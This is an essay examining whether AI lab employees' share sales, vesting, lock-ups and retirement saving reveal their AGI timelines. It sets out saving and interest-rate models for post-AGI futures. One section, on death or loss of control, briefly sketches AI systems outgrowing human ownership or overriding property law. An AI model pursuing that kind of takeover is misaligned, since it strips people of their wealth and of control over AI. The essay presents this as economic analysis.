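# What the personal finances of AI lab staff reveal about their AGI timelines

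## Whose beliefs are in question, and how are these people paid?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the companies building the most capable AI systems, and many people at such companies say AGI, or something close to it, may be only a few years away. An estimate of when AGI will arrive is called a timeline. Useful timelines give probabilities by date (say, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040). Having a short timeline here means thinking AGI is more likely than not within about five years.

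AI lab staff sell their shares or keep them, save for old age or don't, and negotiate their pay. Some outsiders treat these decisions as better evidence of what staff believe than their public statements, and the decisions seem to suggest that staff don't believe AGI is near.

The argument is that if AGI arrives in a few years and remakes the economy, money saved now will buy little that its owner wants later, either because everyone has plenty or because nobody is alive. People rarely give up something today for a reward they expect to be worthless. AI insiders do cash out, save and haggle, so the conclusion is that they don't expect the future they say they expect.

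The Algorithmic Bridge's *Wall Street Is Wrong About Anthropic*, published the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, makes a similar argument. It considers the two futures that Anthropic's staff talk about. In the bad one, everybody dies and the shares stay unsold. In the good one, the shares are worthless too because, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in 2024, "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". But the essay assumes that the employees mean what they say, and aims its argument at the investors who valued the company at $1.5 trillion. It also includes a joke that a person sure of doom might reasonably buy every share on offer and sell them off bit by bit until the end, or might give up trading and go to live in the woods. This somewhat weakens the simple inference from finances to beliefs, since the same belief could lead to opposite portfolios.

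Whether money would lose its value is a question for economics. Even if it would, the argument requires insiders to be nearly certain that AGI is coming soon, and few people are. An engineer who puts 60% on AGI within five years still sees a 40% chance of having to pay rent as usual in 2035, so saving money is not hypocritical. Insiders also have ordinary reasons to sell stock. *AI’s entry-level hiring nightmare is another gift to boomers’ retirement plans* (Gioino, 2026) includes some from Jonny Jonson, a wealth adviser with clients at AI companies: paying off a house, paying for college and diversifying. A young employee's salary, bonus, career and stock may all depend on one company, so moving some of the stock into safer assets need not be a bet against AI.

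A harsher form of the charge is that developers who say they fear extinction must be lying or deceiving themselves, because people who truly feared it would not build AI for pay. This leaves out a combination of motives that insiders describe. According to Digi24's *Motivele pentru care cercetătorii în domeniul AI continuă să construiască sisteme*, a Romanian account of Business Insider's reporting, Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising very capable AI) at Anthropic, said developers persist because of both commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing less responsible rivals. Business Insider also reported that researchers from universities respond better to a mission of saving the world than to a promise of riches, and that the mission makes them more ready to predict catastrophe. If so, recruitment also influences what staff say they believe,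 and their statements are not a reliable standard for judging their finances.

### What insiders have said

Much of what staff said publicly in the autumn of 2026 was about risk, with only loose dates. Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), resigned from Anthropic in September. In a statement that NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reprinted, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If he is right about his colleagues, they see a real chance of extremely capable AI by about 2030, though "could" doesn't imply that they think it more likely than not.

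Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade above 10%, according to Digi24. This figure limits what his AGI timeline could be but does not determine it, because it is the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. A figure of 10% could come from a 50% chance of arrival and a 20% chance of disaster afterwards, or from a 90% chance of arrival and about an 11% chance of disaster. Those are very different AGI forecasts, and because Hubinger's window is ten years, neither shows whether he expects AGI within five.

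Other insiders talk about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build more capable successors. NDTV reported that part of the industry believes the technology has already reached that point, while others put it about a year away. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that the company's largest models can now train smaller ones, which Business Insider took to be an example. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed before listing its shares, the blogger thezvi concluded that "closing the loop" in this way is the company's core business plan and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. Self-improvement is not quite AGI as defined above, because a system might train its successor and still be unable to do most of the intellectual work in a hospital or a court. Someone could therefore expect self-improvement next year,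 hold a much longer AGI timeline, and save for retirement without contradiction.

Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and most of them have published no timeline. Those who speak up are unlikely to be typical, because they are often senior or about to leave. In *The Singularity Paradox*, an essay from the same newsletter as the one on Wall Street, Alberto sets statements by Hubinger and Marks of Anthropic and by Jakub Pachocki and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI beside Coxon's. He also divides staff into people who build AI because they fear what would happen without them and people who build it because they can think of nothing better to do.

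This limits what anyone can learn from company-wide sales. Suppose that staff sell 40% of the shares they are allowed to sell, and that people with short timelines own half of the shares that could be sold. The total would be the same if those people sold 80% of theirs and the sceptics sold none, if the reverse happened, or if everyone sold 40%. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know who sold and what each seller believed. Anthropic's filing does not show even who sold. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* pointed out that the filing lacks the detail on individual holdings needed to show how many employees hold fortunes of $100 million.

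### Pay in shares

Lab staff receive a salary, often a bonus, and equity (shares or rights to shares). Equity is the part that can make them rich, and they have the least control over its timing.

Equity pay commonly takes one of two forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, whatever the share is worth when the option is used. Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.89, and the company listed at $83 a share, so an option with that exercise price was worth about $80 before tax at the listing price. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give the employee a free share once they have met certain conditions.

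Vesting is the schedule by which employees come to own the equity a company has promised them. The service condition for most of Anthropic's RSUs takes four years to satisfy, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The registration statement for the share offering also had to take effect, so until November 2026 an employee could have served the full time and still not owned the shares. Staff who leave early lose what has not vested. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, when employees needed six for their stock to vest, so he received none of it. He kept his equity in OpenAI, his earlier employer.

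A four-year pay schedule is almost as long as a short AGI timeline, so a new recruit with short timelines would receive the last instalments at about the time they expect the world to change. A recruit who took that forecast literally would value those instalments less when comparing job offers.

The sums are very large, but it is hard to tell how much any one employee holds. Anthropic reported that, at the end of June 2026, the shares under option were worth an estimated $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise the options. Options that staff could already exercise accounted for $50.1 billion of this, so nearly half was still unvested. After the listing, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gave a reported total of $232 billion for the employees' combined equity. That averages about $44 million each, but the equity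 is not evenly divided. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of the present staff have joined since, and most of those are less than halfway through a four-year vesting schedule. The large holdings presumably belong to people who joined early. Even so, The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press coverage, reports that nearly all the staff are now millionaires. It also describes them as less concerned with money than with what humans will do once AI has taken the jobs.

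### Turning shares into cash

People cannot always sell their vested shares. When Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho in July, he had just started a company and was trying not to think about his vested OpenAI equity, which he could not sell. Because he had no choice about keeping the shares, the fact that he still held them is not evidence of faith in OpenAI or in AGI.

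The main obstacle to selling shares in a private company is that they have no public market. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warned investors of this in October. US law also treats shares that a company issues privately as restricted securities, which holders may resell to the public only under certain rules. Under the usual one, Rule 144, eligible holders may sell more freely once the company has been subject to public reporting requirements for at least 90 days, according to the law firm Cooley's prospectus template. Private companies also commonly restrict transfers in their share agreements.

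Staff of a private lab instead get an occasional tender offer, in which the company or an outside investor offers to buy shares at a set price, up to a limit, before a deadline. In December 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock. Fortune (2024) reported that only people who had received their RSUs more than two years earlier could take part. They had until 24 December to decide whether to sell and how much, up to a personal cap. OpenAI has since bought shares itself. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* describes a 2026 deal with current and former employees that valued the company at $852 billion. Anthropic completed a tender offer in April 2026 for just under 180 million shares at $25.91 each, about $4.66 billion in all.

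These rules limit what a sale can show about an employee's beliefs. An employee who needs a deposit for a house cannot wait for a convenient month, because the next offer may be a year away or never come. People with less than two years' tenure do not appear in the figures. A sales total near the limit may reflect only where the buyer set it.

An initial public offering (IPO) creates the public market that private shares lack. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but employees could sell only in stages because of a lock-up, which Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* defines as an agreement not to sell shares for a fixed period after an IPO. Lock-ups are meant to stop insiders from selling all at once and pushing the price down. Eligible employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day. IBTimes UK reports that they could sell a further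 35% once Anthropic published its annual results for 2026, though Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* ties this release to the first quarterly results. The seven co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

After those two openings, most Anthropic staff must sell through a 10b5-1 plan, in which the employee commits in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date. The US securities regulator requires at least 30 days between the plan and the sale, and Mint reported that Anthropic is extending that to 60 for many employees. These rules are meant to prevent insider trading, but they also mean that the date of a sale no longer shows when the seller decided to sell. Shares sold the morning after an alarming AI result reflect a decision made at least a month earlier,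 and quite possibly two.

### Whose sales outsiders can see

Directors, senior officers and very large shareholders of a listed American company must report their trades to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, usually on Form 4, but ordinary employees don't have to. That is why the press could report within a week that Anthropic's founders had filed to sell stock. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, conceded that their motives were impossible to determine. For the other 5,300 or so people, the public learns at most how many shares the lock-up releases on each date.

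Protos' *AI insiders had already cashed out $7.4 billion before stocks crashed* examines 282 Form 4s from May to October 2026 and finds $7.39 billion of stock sales, all by leaders of nine companies, including Nvidia, Oracle and Broadcom. Most of the nine make chips and other hardware. Their executives may hold views on AGI, but the timelines in dispute are those of AI lab staff.

The beliefs of researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta are in question too, but these researchers hardly appear in the record. Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, and Meta have both been publicly traded for many years, so their staff can sell shares through a broker once the shares have vested. Large technology companies typically bar staff from trading during blackout periods and otherwise let them choose when to sell. No tender offer groups the sales on one date, and no company announces a total. A DeepMind researcher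 could have sold every share on the day it vested for ten years, out of scepticism or prudence, and journalists would have had nothing to report.

The evidence is therefore mostly about OpenAI and Anthropic because of how the two companies are financed, not because their employees' beliefs are more interesting. Anthropic's staff no longer need tender offers now that they can sell on a public market, so their sales will become as hard to pick out from daily trading as those of staff at Alphabet and Meta.

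## Will money matter after AGI?

The charge that lab staff don't believe what they say assumes that AGI will leave money with little use. People who expect AGI soon disagree about this. Some think machines will make so much that nobody will need savings, while others think people will be dead or powerless and unable to spend them. Many technology workers now fear nearly the reverse, that wages will collapse and only people who already own shares or machines will do well. Someone could also expect AGI by 2030 but think the wider economy will change so slowly that ordinary financial planning still works.

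People with identical timelines would therefore handle money differently, depending on which future they expect.

| Future | What it requires | Behaviour it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Machines make almost everything, and people without savings get a share | Little saving for old age |
| Death or loss of control | AI kills people, or stops respecting what they own | Spending soon, or paying for work to prevent it |
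| Capital matters more | AI replaces workers, and owners keep their property | Heavy saving, mostly in shares |
| Slow change | Factories, laws and habits take many years to catch up with AI | Ordinary saving |

### Abundance

Elon Musk, who founded the AI lab xAI, argues that people won't need to save for retirement in a future of abundance. On a podcast in January 2026, he told listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" because "it won't matter", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. He also predicted that AI would surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement will be 'irrelevant' in abundant future* reports that he qualified his claim, saying that saving will be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true".

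*Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises an argument Musk made in June, as SpaceX's stock market listing made him the first trillionaire. He argued that robots will produce goods and services faster than the supply of money grows, so prices will fall and eventually nobody will need currency. But falling prices alone wouldn't make savings pointless, because each saved dollar would buy more, leaving people who saved better off than people who didn't. Savings would become pointless only if people without them could still get what they wanted, which depends on who owns the robots and whether the owners share.

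Musk assumes that the people who gain from AI will share their wealth through what he calls a "universal high income". Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune she worries that they will ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. When podcast host Peter Diamandis asked Musk how society could reach universal high income instead of social unrest, Musk predicted both, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026). Anyone who expects years of unrest before abundance arrives has a good reason to keep some money.

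Even with great abundance, some things would still have to be rationed. Musk guessed in the same conversation that the currency of the future will be "essentially just" wattage, which implies that energy would still be worth paying for. The blogger L Rudolf L argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that wherever many parties trade there will be prices, because any abundance is finite and people must divide it somehow. Ben Thompson is more optimistic in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He argues that if AI can do every job, everyone can have every material good, so it may not matter who owns the robots. He expects people to keep wanting things made by other people and competing for status. In a footnote, he says he is encouraging his daughter to pursue art and also working hard to build up capital for her.

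OpenAI has made a weaker claim than Musk's. By 2023 it was advising investors in its for-profit company to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". This was not a forecast that money would be worthless. The same notice warned that investors could lose their money and that the company might never make a profit, so its purpose was partly legal. Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes a passage that sets this warning beside a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". The light cone is everything that could ever be reached from here. If OpenAI did capture it, and the law still recognised shares, its investors would have made the best investments in history.

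### Death or loss of control

If AI kills everyone, savings are worthless. It is less clear that they would be worthless if people survived but lost control, because people might still own shares on paper.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi describes two ways in which those shares could stop counting. If the law allows AI systems to own property, which they might need in order to trade, they would invest better than people and their holdings would grow faster. Humans would eventually own a sliver of the economy, even if nobody broke a law. If the law forbids AI ownership, somebody would have to enforce it against systems more capable than the enforcers. Zvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

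The worry has some historical support. In the forum discussion *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, one contributor notes that revolutionaries took the nobles' capital by force, then imagines some nobles instead making the laws so complicated that the others lose their wealth by due process. Lab shareholders could lose their wealth the same way, through a series of legal changes that most of them don't understand.

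The more likely someone thinks it is that money will stop mattering after AGI, the less they should value future money. A person who puts the chance at 10% should value it about a tenth less, roughly the effect of two years' interest at 5%. A person who puts it at 90% should value it about nine-tenths less, but few insiders have publicly claimed a probability anything like that high.

### Capital matters more than ever

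Economists divide income into wages and what owners earn from capital, such as machines, buildings and software. Wages have made up about 60% of income for hundreds of years, according to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell. The third answer is that AGI would end this pattern, and that saving beforehand would be more important than ever.

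L Rudolf L argues that money is surprisingly hard to turn into results. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when his rocket company Blue Origin got going. SpaceX started two years later and had much less funding for most of its history, but it still beat Blue Origin because it had better people. AI would remove this obstacle, since anyone with enough computing power could run copies of a star AI researcher. Money would then buy much more than it does now, but most people would gain much less from working because employers and governments would no longer need what they can offer. L Rudolf L concludes that people with significant capital at that moment would have a permanent advantage over everyone else.

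In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discuss the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality grows without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer adds little, and as owners accumulate hammers, the return on each one falls while the worker's time becomes more valuable. If the amount of capital doubles and the return on each unit falls by 60%, owners as a group earn 20% less than before. If the return falls by only 30%, they earn 40% more. Robots that don't need workers would stay useful as they multiplied, so returns would fall slowly and the owners' share of income would climb towards 100%.

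Most people would have little wealth when AGI arrives. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no stocks in 2022. They advise anyone who wants a noticeable share of the future to accumulate capital early and invest in private companies with valuable AI technology. Lab staff with equity have already done this, though not necessarily for that reason.

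Technology workers call the people who miss out the "permanent underclass". Jasmine Sun, who lives among AI researchers in San Francisco, wrote in the New York Times in April 2026 that most people she knows in the industry think "the median person is screwed", according to extracts in New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse* (2026). *Is $500K in SF the permanent underclass?* (2026) recounts a widely shared post by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. He wrote that roughly 10,000 people who had worked at companies like OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia could now retire, and that people making under $500,000 could work their whole lives and never reach that point.

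Das's number is one investor's guess, and Sun concedes, in the version of the essay that CuencaHighLife carries, that most economists and AI experts do not expect this scenario. Still, an engineer who shares the fear would want to turn work into assets as quickly as possible, especially if they expected AGI soon. Musk's remark would lead them to do the opposite.

Economists have objected to the extreme version of the argument. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise the owners' share but doubts that the share will approach 100%. He uses the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for equipment when relative prices change. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. The owners' share grows as capital accumulates if the elasticity is above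 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Most estimates from past data are well below 1, but Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise the elasticity.

It would take much more than that for the owners' share to reach 100%. Either AI must leave no task in which people have an advantage, or capital must grow without limit. Capital can do that only if one more machine always earns enough to cover wear, obsolescence and the 3–5% a year that savers want for waiting to spend their money, however many machines already exist. A shortage of land would eventually prevent this. Fast progress could too, because each new generation of AI makes the last one obsolete and investors need compensation for the loss. Albrecht thinks the owners' share could settle at 50%, 60% or 70%.

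This dispute matters less to an AI engineer than to an economist. If the owners' share rose from 40% to 70%, salaries would be in danger and capital would be worth having, even if the share rose no further. A bigger problem is that particular shares could still lose value. Trammell and Patel expect the dividends from a broad stock fund to rise but add that stock prices may fall, as they might if high interest rates made future dividends worth less today. Someone who needed to sell during the transition could do badly despite being right about AGI.

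### Tax, property and land

Owners benefit only if governments let them keep the proceeds. Trammell and Patel want a steep, worldwide tax on capital, which would reduce the return on the saving they advise. They think redistribution would be easier in one respect, since a state that no longer needs people to work hard would not have to let them keep most of what they earn. But owners can move their investments. At a 5% annual return, an investor who sends all new investment to a low-tax country takes around a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one, compared with a year at a 100% return.

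L Rudolf L doubts that governments would even try to redistribute wealth. Drawing on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, he writes that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from deliberate political choice. Zvi disagrees. He expects massive redistribution if voters keep control of the government, and says an economy this rich could support everyone with a very small tax. In November 2026, California's proposed billionaire tax failed after Silicon Valley's richest people outspent its supporters by more than ten to one, according to Fortune. This is weak evidence for L Rudolf L's view, because billionaires can leave a state more easily than a country and Californians were not voting amid mass unemployment.

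Altman's change of view on redistribution fits the argument about capital. Rogelberg reports that Altman once advocated universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) and now prefers "collective ownership". If most income is about to go to owners, a stake in the companies is better protection than a payment that a later government could cut.

Redistribution through a universal income might also give everyone a comfortable minimum, making a pension unnecessary, while the rich still compete for things that robots cannot make more of. Trammell and Patel suggest that the very rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but would not want the ordinary houses around Kansas City. Much of the value of a city house comes from being near other people, which Trammell and Patel expect to matter less after full automation. A house in San Francisco, whose price depends on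 well-paid jobs nearby, may therefore be a poor store of wealth for someone who expects AGI.

Undeveloped land has better long-term prospects. Owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel see few signs of this share rising. They think it would presumably reach 100% if robots filled the world with factories and solar panels, but that it might stay low for a long time before then.

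### The gap between AGI and a changed economy

AGI could do intellectual work, but it would not by itself build a house or harvest wheat. For food and housing to become nearly free, people or AI systems would have to design capable robots, build factories to make them, find the power to run them and put them to work on farms and building sites. AI might speed up the design, as Thompson allows in Stratechery, but building the factories and robots would still take time. Even if the number of robots doubled every year, it would take ten years to grow a thousandfold. Rogelberg notes that Optimus, the humanoid robot Musk wants to provide 80% of Tesla's value, has had multiple production delays.

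Musk expects AI to surpass all humans combined by 2030, but he expects work to become optional later, in 10 to 20 years, or roughly between 2035 and 2045. Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that money would stop being relevant "if you go out long enough", for which he gave no date. He also claimed in January 2026 that AI could already do half or more of the jobs that don't involve "shaping atoms". If he was right, AI reached that level while most people were still earning wages and paying rent as before.

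Past changes in work took far longer. Thompson points out that 81% of American workers were in agriculture in 1810 and only about 1% two centuries later. AI could spread much faster than tractors did, because a company can deliver software to millions of customers without building anything near them. But fast adoption would not make everyone rich at once. L Rudolf L calculates that if American billionaires gave away 1% of their wealth, that wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. He thinks this would happen quickly if the economy doubled every few months. At one doubling every six months, it would take eight years.

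AI would probably lower the price of legal advice or software before it lowered the price of rent or nursing care. A programmer might lose a salary years before the cost of living fell, so short timelines are a reason to have savings for those years at least. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people who go through the transition with little savings might be unable to support themselves afterwards if AGI takes their jobs and nobody redistributes the gains.

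How long money will keep mattering after AGI is mostly guesswork, and economists are generally more cautious than Musk about how fast automation will spread. But the answer changes what a short timeline implies, because an engineer who correctly expects AGI by 2031 may still have rent to pay in 2035.

### What leaders ask to be paid

Musk's pursuit of wealth seems at odds with a belief that money will soon be irrelevant. When he told people not to save, he had recently gone to court over a $139 billion Tesla pay package, although he was already worth an estimated $700 billion, according to Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement*. The SpaceX listing in June took his fortune past $1.1 trillion. Musk replied "Yeah, pretty much" when Diamandis asked him whether money was losing its value just as he was becoming a multi-trillionaire.

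Musk's defenders can answer that he wants control and doesn't need to spend the money. He describes his wealth as "some percentage ownership in companies that I built" and says it isn't sitting in a bank account. Shares usually come with votes, so a larger holding gives him more say over what his companies do with AI and robots. He could believe that groceries will soon be free and still want more shares. Short timelines would make getting control more urgent, because decisions at AI companies would matter most around the time AGI arrives.

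This answer makes his behaviour consistent, but it changes what he is predicting. If shares still give people power after AGI, ownership still matters, and a universal high income would leave everyone else comfortable but without influence. That is close to the future L Rudolf L fears. The lawsuit also can't show that he wanted control, since a man who simply wanted to win, or who thought Tesla owed him the money, would have gone to court too. A choice between money and control, such as giving up some of the money for more votes, would be better evidence.

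Ordinary employees can't give the same answer, because they own far too little of the company to influence its decisions. The average Anthropic employee's holding, about $44 million, is roughly 0.003% of the company. An employee who cares what those shares are worth probably cares about what the money can buy.

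## What should someone who expects AGI soon do with their money?

Whether to save a dollar or spend it now depends on how much the saver will have later anyway, because an extra dollar matters more to someone with little, and on the chance that the dollar will still buy anything. Expecting AGI soon can change both, and one change may favor saving while the other favors spending.

### If money may stop mattering

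Suppose someone with $100 and no other income must divide it between spending now and spending later. Economists often assume log utility, which means that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who already spends twice as much. If the money earns no interest and the person cares equally about now and later, the best plan is to spend $50 now and save $50.

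Now suppose there is a probability p that savings will turn out to be useless, through either abundance or extinction. An extra saved dollar makes no difference in those futures, so the person should choose the amount saved, s, that maximises

log(100 − s) + (1 − p) × log(s)

At the best s, the last dollar spent and the last dollar saved are worth the same, so 1/(100 − s) = (1 − p)/s. Solving this gives the share of wealth to save:

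(1 − p)/(2 − p)

The best share to save is 50% when p is 0, 33% when p is 0.5 and 17% when p is 0.8. At p = 0.5, a person with $100 spends $67 now and saves $33. Having half as much to spend later makes each later dollar worth twice as much, which exactly offsets the 50% chance that it will be useless.

David Denkenberger, who studies global catastrophes, has proposed a simpler rule for retirement, which is to estimate the chance that transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) will not have arrived by the time you retire, then save that percentage of what you would normally save. Someone who would normally save 50% would save 25% if they saw a 50% chance of transformative AI arriving by then, and 10% if they saw an 80% chance. Both figures are lower than the model recommends. The rule ignores that when you have saved less, each dollar is worth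 more to you in the futures where you need the money. Denkenberger says his early calculations also pointed to saving somewhat more, but he thinks people are more likely to use a simple rule. He makes exceptions for people who expect AI to take their job soon and for people whose employers add generously to their pensions.

The p in the model is the probability that AGI arrives and makes money useless. An engineer who is 80% sure that AGI will arrive before she needs her savings, but thinks money has an even chance of still being useful afterward, has a p of 0.4 and should save 37.5% of her wealth instead of 50%. Someone certain of AGI who gives money the same even chance should still save a third. So a short timeline by itself predicts a fairly modest cut in saving.

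The model also treats "later" as a single date, which hides the difference between saving for next year and saving for 2060. A 50% chance of AGI within five years is about 13% a year. If AGI were sure to make money useless, and the yearly chance never changed, a dollar saved for one year would have an 87% chance of being useful, and a dollar saved for 30 years would have less than a 2% chance. Real forecasts are less extreme, because someone who saw 2035 arrive without AGI would probably decide it was harder than they had thought. But a short timeline is still a much stronger argument against a pension than against a savings account. In the forum discussion *Rational retirement plans*, one contributor suggests that a 20-year-old who expects the world to end around 2043 could buy a retirement fund with a target date of 2040 instead of 2075.

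Pensions can still be worthwhile for people with very short timelines. Another contributor to that discussion points out that refusing an employer's matching contribution amounts to taking a pay cut. Americans can generally withdraw money early from a 401(k), the standard workplace pension, if they pay income tax and a 10% penalty. If an employer matches contributions dollar for dollar, a worker who puts in $1 and takes everything out a few years later gets $1.80 after the penalty but before income tax, provided the employer's share has vested. A worker who expects AGI in five years should therefore still take the match.

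### If wages may stop instead

Most people's main asset is their future pay. Consider a worker who earns $100 now and will earn $100 later. Without AGI, this worker has no reason to save, because spending is already equal in both periods.

If there is a 50% chance that money will become useless, the same worker should borrow $33, spend $133 now and live on the remaining $67 if AGI does not arrive. This assumes an interest-free loan, but it shows the direction of the incentive.

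Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that AI takes the worker's job while savings keep their value. Half the time the worker will have wages and savings later, and half the time only savings, so the quantity to maximise is

log(100 − s) + ½ log(100 + s) + ½ log(s)

Setting the value of a dollar now equal to its expected value later gives s² + 25s − 2,500 = 0, whose positive solution is about 39. So of two workers with the same pay, tastes and 50% chance of AGI, one should borrow $33 and the other should save $39.

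Saving here works like insurance, so even a small risk justifies quite a lot of it. A 10% chance of losing all wages justifies saving $20, compared with $50 if the loss is certain. Most of the effect therefore appears long before anyone is confident that AGI is near, and even a sceptical engineer who concedes a one-in-ten risk to her job has a good reason to save.

People who expect a mixture of futures should usually save too. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI, and that AGI is equally likely to make money useless or to end wages while leaving savings intact. The best plan is to save about $28. Even if the worker thinks money would be useless in nine out of ten AGI futures, the best plan is to save about $8, which is more than a colleague who doesn't expect AGI should save.

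This result depends heavily on log utility, under which having nothing to spend is infinitely bad, so a worker with any chance of having no income must save something. If the government guaranteed $20 to everyone whose wages had vanished, the worker with a 50% chance of losing their job would save about $29 instead of $39. If it guaranteed $50, they would save about $16. How much a person should save today therefore depends partly on whether governments will share the gains from AI.

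AGI might also make savings grow enormously. With log utility, this would not change the best amount to save, because a hundredfold return adds the same satisfaction whatever the amount saved. Someone who would gain very little from spending beyond a comfortable level should save less, since even small savings would grow to be enough.

There may also be new things to buy. One contributor to *Rational retirement plans* imagines a company using superhuman AI to cure most diseases and reverse ageing, with a waiting list based on wealth as well as illness. For perhaps one year, or perhaps twenty, having money might then save a person's life. Someone who expected that would want to have as much money as possible when AGI arrived, even if nearly everything became free soon afterwards.

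So short timelines alone do not predict low saving. An outsider would also need to know what the person expects to happen to wages and property, and few insiders have said what they expect.

### What would happen to interest rates?

If many people expected AGI soon, their saving and borrowing should show up in the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow against their future income, and people who expect to die have little reason to lend. In both cases lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. The standard formula, the Ramsey rule, is

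r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how heavily people discount the future (including for the chance that they will be dead), g is the growth rate, and σ measures how strongly people want to keep their spending steady. With log utility (σ = 1), if ρ is 1% and growth is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone knew that AI would raise growth to 30%, the interest rate would be 31%.

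Another version of the model includes uncertainty. AI has some probability of arriving each year, and when it does, there is a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Otherwise, it raises growth to 30%. The 30-year real interest rate is 13.0 percentage points higher than it would be without AI if there is a 50% chance of arrival within five years, and 6.5 points higher if there is a 50% chance within ten. These increases are close to the yearly chances of arrival, about 13% and 7%, because lenders need compensation for the risk that they will be repaid when money is no use to them.

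The actual 30-year rate on inflation-protected US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years. The model could not show whether investors who did expect AI were hopeful or afraid, since changing the probability of extinction from 0% to 100% raised the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

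In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that expectations of higher growth raise long-term real interest rates. Evidence on the effect of expecting extinction is much harder to find, so their original post relied on studies of people whose own life expectancy had changed. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This suggests people change their long-term plans when they expect a short future. But a genetic test is much more certain than a forecast about AI, so these studies can't show how strongly a researcher should react to a one-in-five chance of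 catastrophe.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people who expect a richer world expect to be richer themselves. The worker who saves $39 doesn't expect that. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which workers like this push interest rates down. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. Chow and his co-authors had anticipated this objection and replied that rich investors have the most influence on prices, so future AI billionaires' wish to spend early should outweigh everyone else's caution.

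Maresca had earlier reached the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), which assumes that each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the AI is invented. Households in the model compete to be rich at that moment, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. They also save more and consume less in the short term, according to his forum post *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*. The newsletter Blockworks quotes him as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

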